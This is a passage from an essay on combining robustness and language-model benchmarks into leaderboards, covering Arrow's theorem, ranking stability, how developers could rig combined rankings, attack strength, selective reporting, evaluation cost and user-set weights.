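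- The combined order of A and B depends only on how the benchmarks rank those two.
- The rule gives a ranking for every possible set of results.

Mean win rate violates the third condition. Pairwise majority satisfies it but may not produce a ranking. In Zhang and Hardt's example with three models and nine tasks, the first model beats the second on six tasks, the second beats the third on seven, and the third beats the first on five.

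*Beyond Arrow* (2026) replies that the theorem requires a rule to work for every logically possible set of rankings, and that consistent rules become possible when the rankings share some structure. For example, rankings are single-peaked if the models can be arranged in a line so that, on every benchmark, models rank lower the further they are from that benchmark's winner in either direction. The four models above fit this pattern in the order HE, AS, BDM, HAT. With single-peaked rankings and an odd number of benchmarks, majority votes can't produce a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. But four models with only two distinct rankings are an easy case, and a hundred models would be much less likely to fit on such a line.

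### Diversity and stability

Arrow's theorem doesn't say how unstable a combined ranking will be in practice, so Zhang and Hardt measured it. They defined the *diversity* of a benchmark suite as the degree to which its tasks disagree about the order of the models. For m models and n tasks, add up each model's ranks over all the tasks, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Then

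diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m))

Diversity is 0 if every task gives the same ranking and close to 1 if the rankings are unrelated. In the four-model example, the rank totals are 5, 5, 10 and 10, so S is 25 and the diversity is 0.44.

For suites that average scores, Zhang and Hardt measured *sensitivity* by replacing some of each task's labels with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task but keeps their order, so it amounts to lowering the task's weight in the average. They then searched for the mix of noise levels that changed the combined ranking most. For the four models, such reweighting can reverse the order of at most two of the six pairs.

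Sensitivity rose with diversity (correlation 0.96). The Open LLM Leaderboard, which combines six varied language tests, had a diversity of 0.82, and reweighting could reverse the order of 54% of its model pairs. SuperGLUE, a set of eight more similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and reweighting could reverse 12%. For suites that use mean win rate, Zhang and Hardt added weaker models instead of noise and found a correlation of 0.61.

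Part of this trade-off is arithmetic, since no weights can change the order of the models when every task ranks them the same way. The noise was also extreme. It could leave as few as 1% of a task's labels intact, which makes one task count a hundred times as much as another. When the noise had to leave at least half the labels in every task intact, the share of reversed pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell from 54% to 13%. None of the suites tests image classifiers against adversarial attacks.

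The trade-off still matters for anyone designing a combined robustness ranking. Results on CIFAR-10.1 follow the CIFAR-10 ranking so closely that including them would barely change it, but they would also add little new information. Unforeseen attacks add the most information but make the combined ranking unstable. This is a good reason to publish each benchmark's results in a separate column and leave out the combined rank.

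### How hard a combined ranking is to rig

Publishing a combined rank gives developers a reason to train on the tests that count towards it. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a suite's datasets a developer would have to train on to put a chosen model first. They assumed that the model gets a perfect score on every dataset it trains on and that its other scores stay the same.

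Under the mean, if the suite has m datasets, the model must gain a total of m times its deficit in average score. The developer picks the datasets with the most room for improvement and stops when the gains add up to that total. Under the median, the model must match the best rival's median on about half of the datasets. Pairwise majority requires it to match or beat each rival on at least half of them, and mean win rate requires it to catch up with every rival over the suite as a whole.

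| Rule | MMLU, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

*Datasets needed for a typical model (the median over all models) on two language-model suites.*

Strong models need to train on fewer subjects to reach first place. On MMLU, three of the 22 models (14%) could each rank first by mean score after training on five subjects or fewer. Under pairwise majority and mean win rate, one model (5%) could, presumably the one already in first place.

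Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the optimal set of datasets is NP-hard under mean win rate. This difficulty offers little practical protection, since they found exact solutions for both suites with ordinary optimisation software.

The rule that is hardest to rig gives results that depend on which other models are included. HELM, a large test suite for language models, began with mean win rate and switched to mean scores in 2025, partly because of this dependence.

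On a robustness benchmark, corruption types or attacks would take the place of datasets. Assuming perfect scores would then overstate the developer's gains, since the model that Li, Klein and colleagues trained on the LAION-C distortions reached 88%. Assuming that other scores stay the same would understate the gains, because training on one kind of noise also helps against similar kinds. A developer might therefore need to train on fewer corruption types than the method suggests. If the corruption set were secret, the developer would find it much harder to choose what to train on.

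### The case for one leaderboard

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench after examining looser, broader comparisons that had proved flawed. DEEPSEC tested many combinations of attacks and defences, but it averaged over attacks, judged models under threat models they hadn't trained for, and used excessively large perturbations. RobustML collected claims about defences and relied on outsiders to test them, which happened too rarely. A third project ranked models by a single attack that uses only the model's final answer, and it overestimated their robustness.

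One board with one fixed test avoids most of these problems. Every model is tested with the same code under the threat model it was trained for, so scores are comparable. The test takes little enough compute that the organisers can run it themselves. Researchers know where AutoAttack fails because many of them have used it and tried to beat it on the same task. If the same people spread their effort over twenty threat models, each would get far less scrutiny.

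Rankings on a single leaderboard also predict rankings on other tests fairly well. Models keep almost the same order on newly collected CIFAR-10 images, and overall rankings on other tasks also agree. Li and colleagues list the ranks of 20 leading ImageNet models on the original test and under all the shifts combined. Only 18 of the 190 pairs change order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.81, and the top three stay the same. For 19 CIFAR-10 ℓ2 models, tau is 0.88. Someone choosing among these models by leaderboard rank would rarely make a serious mistake.

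The prediction is weaker on the most important leaderboard, CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, where tau is 0.56 among the ten best models. It can also fail badly for whole groups of models. HAT's collapse under noise affected only one version of that method, but Li and colleagues saw similar collapses in all the models they tested that used AutoAugment or IDBH, two ways of altering training images. A developer could not have foreseen these collapses from the models' ranks on clean photographs.

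Croce and colleagues don't present their leaderboard as sufficient. They named other leaderboards they might add, including ones for adversarial patches, for several norms at once and for attacks that models weren't trained against. As of 2026, the leaderboards still cover only ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ2 attacks and corruptions.

### Weak attacks in new suites

The most serious objection to reporting more benchmarks is that the added results may rest on weak attacks. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero, 2026) illustrates this risk in a small study that compares four small networks on seven medical image datasets. It reports each network's average rank under four conditions. FGSM is a one-step gradient attack.

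| Network | Unaltered | Corrupted | FGSM | PGD, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZACH-ViT | 1.57 | 1.57 | 2.00 | 2.29 |
| ABMIL | behind the top two | 3.14 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

The format is useful because it shows that the network with the best average rank on unaltered and corrupted images loses first place under PGD. But ABMIL goes from last of the four under FGSM to first under PGD, so the ranking depends on the strength of the attack, and neither attack is strong by current standards. AutoAttack might change the order again or break all four networks almost completely. Averaging ranks over seven datasets also makes small differences look more reliable than they are. On unaltered images, ZACH-ViT has an average rank of 1.57 and the runner-up 1.71, a gap equivalent to one place on one dataset.

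Li and colleagues partly answered this objection by checking their fast attack against AutoAttack, but they did not similarly check the four attacks that aren't based on ℓp norms, against which HE does very well.

The other reply is to flag doubtful results and invite outsiders to attack them, as RobustBench already does. A new column could be labeled "provisional" until outsiders have tested its results. Its low scores are still informative in the meantime, because a weak attack can only overstate robustness. BDM's 35.8% under unforeseen attacks therefore reflects a real weakness, but HE's 46.2% may only reflect weak attacks.

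### Choosing which results to publish

More benchmarks give researchers more chances to find one on which their method looks good. If a new method is exactly as good as its rival and the benchmarks are independent, it has a 97% chance of leading on at least one of five. Real benchmarks overlap, which lowers that figure, but the temptation to report selectively remains. The HE paper could accurately highlight the third column of the four-model table, and the HAT paper the first.

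Ethayarajh and Jurafsky answer that leaderboards should require the full set of figures. Other researchers had suggested that developers publish more statistics voluntarily, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think developers have little incentive to do so unless a leaderboard requires it. On a robustness leaderboard, the organisers would fix the list of tests in advance, run every test on every entry and publish all the results.

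This would not stop developers from testing many private variants and submitting the best one, a weakness a single leaderboard shares. Gordienko and colleagues cite a detailed 2025 account of systematic gaming on Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes.

### The cost of testing

OODRobustBench runs 86 attacks on each model. It uses MM5, which is faster than AutoAttack, for 82 of them, and those 82 together take about as long as two and a half runs of AutoAttack. Using AutoAttack for all 86 would take more than 80 times as long as the evaluation for an ordinary leaderboard entry.

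Sampling could reduce the computation further. CIFAR-10-C has 75 combinations of corruption and severity, and attacking all 10,000 images under each takes 75 runs. Organisers could instead assign each image one combination at random, about 133 images per combination, and attack every image once, for a total of one run. The average over all corruptions would then have a standard error of at most 0.5 points. Scores for individual corruption types would be less precise, with a standard error of up to 1.9 points, but still precise enough to show HAT's 46-point fall under Gaussian noise.

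Adding other datasets costs more because it requires training a new network, which faster attacks don't make any cheaper. Large laboratories can afford this more easily than small ones. But Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that wider reporting could help groups with little money. If leaderboards also listed model size, speed and energy use, these groups could compete on efficiency even when they couldn't afford the most accurate model.

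### Who sets the weights

Any overall score depends on weights that someone chose. In OODRobustBench's overall score under shift, each unforeseen attack counts for one twelfth of the total, each alternative test set for one sixteenth and each corruption type for one sixtieth. The pixel-moving attack StAdv therefore counts five times as much as the fog corruption, and it's hard to think of a principle that would justify that ratio.

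How examples are weighted within a single test set also affects rankings. *How Robust are Model Rankings* (Mishra and Arunkumar, 2021) ranked ten language models on film reviews, then gave harder reviews more weight, using three measures of difficulty. Between six and nine of the ten models changed rank, depending on the measure, though the six changes came from only three swaps between neighbouring models.

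Mishra and Arunkumar, like Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, conclude that users should set the weights themselves. No ranking can suit everyone, so the leaderboard should publish the separate figures and let each user re-rank the models or filter out unsuitable ones. Mishra and Arunkumar built a prototype and tried it with commercial product teams, who found that it cut their development and testing effort by 41% on average.

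A conventional leaderboard has the same problem, since it gives one test all the weight. With separate figures, a user who expects only new photographs and small ℓ∞ changes would choose BDM from the four models, while one who worries about unfamiliar attacks would choose AS, though stronger attacks on AS could change that choice.
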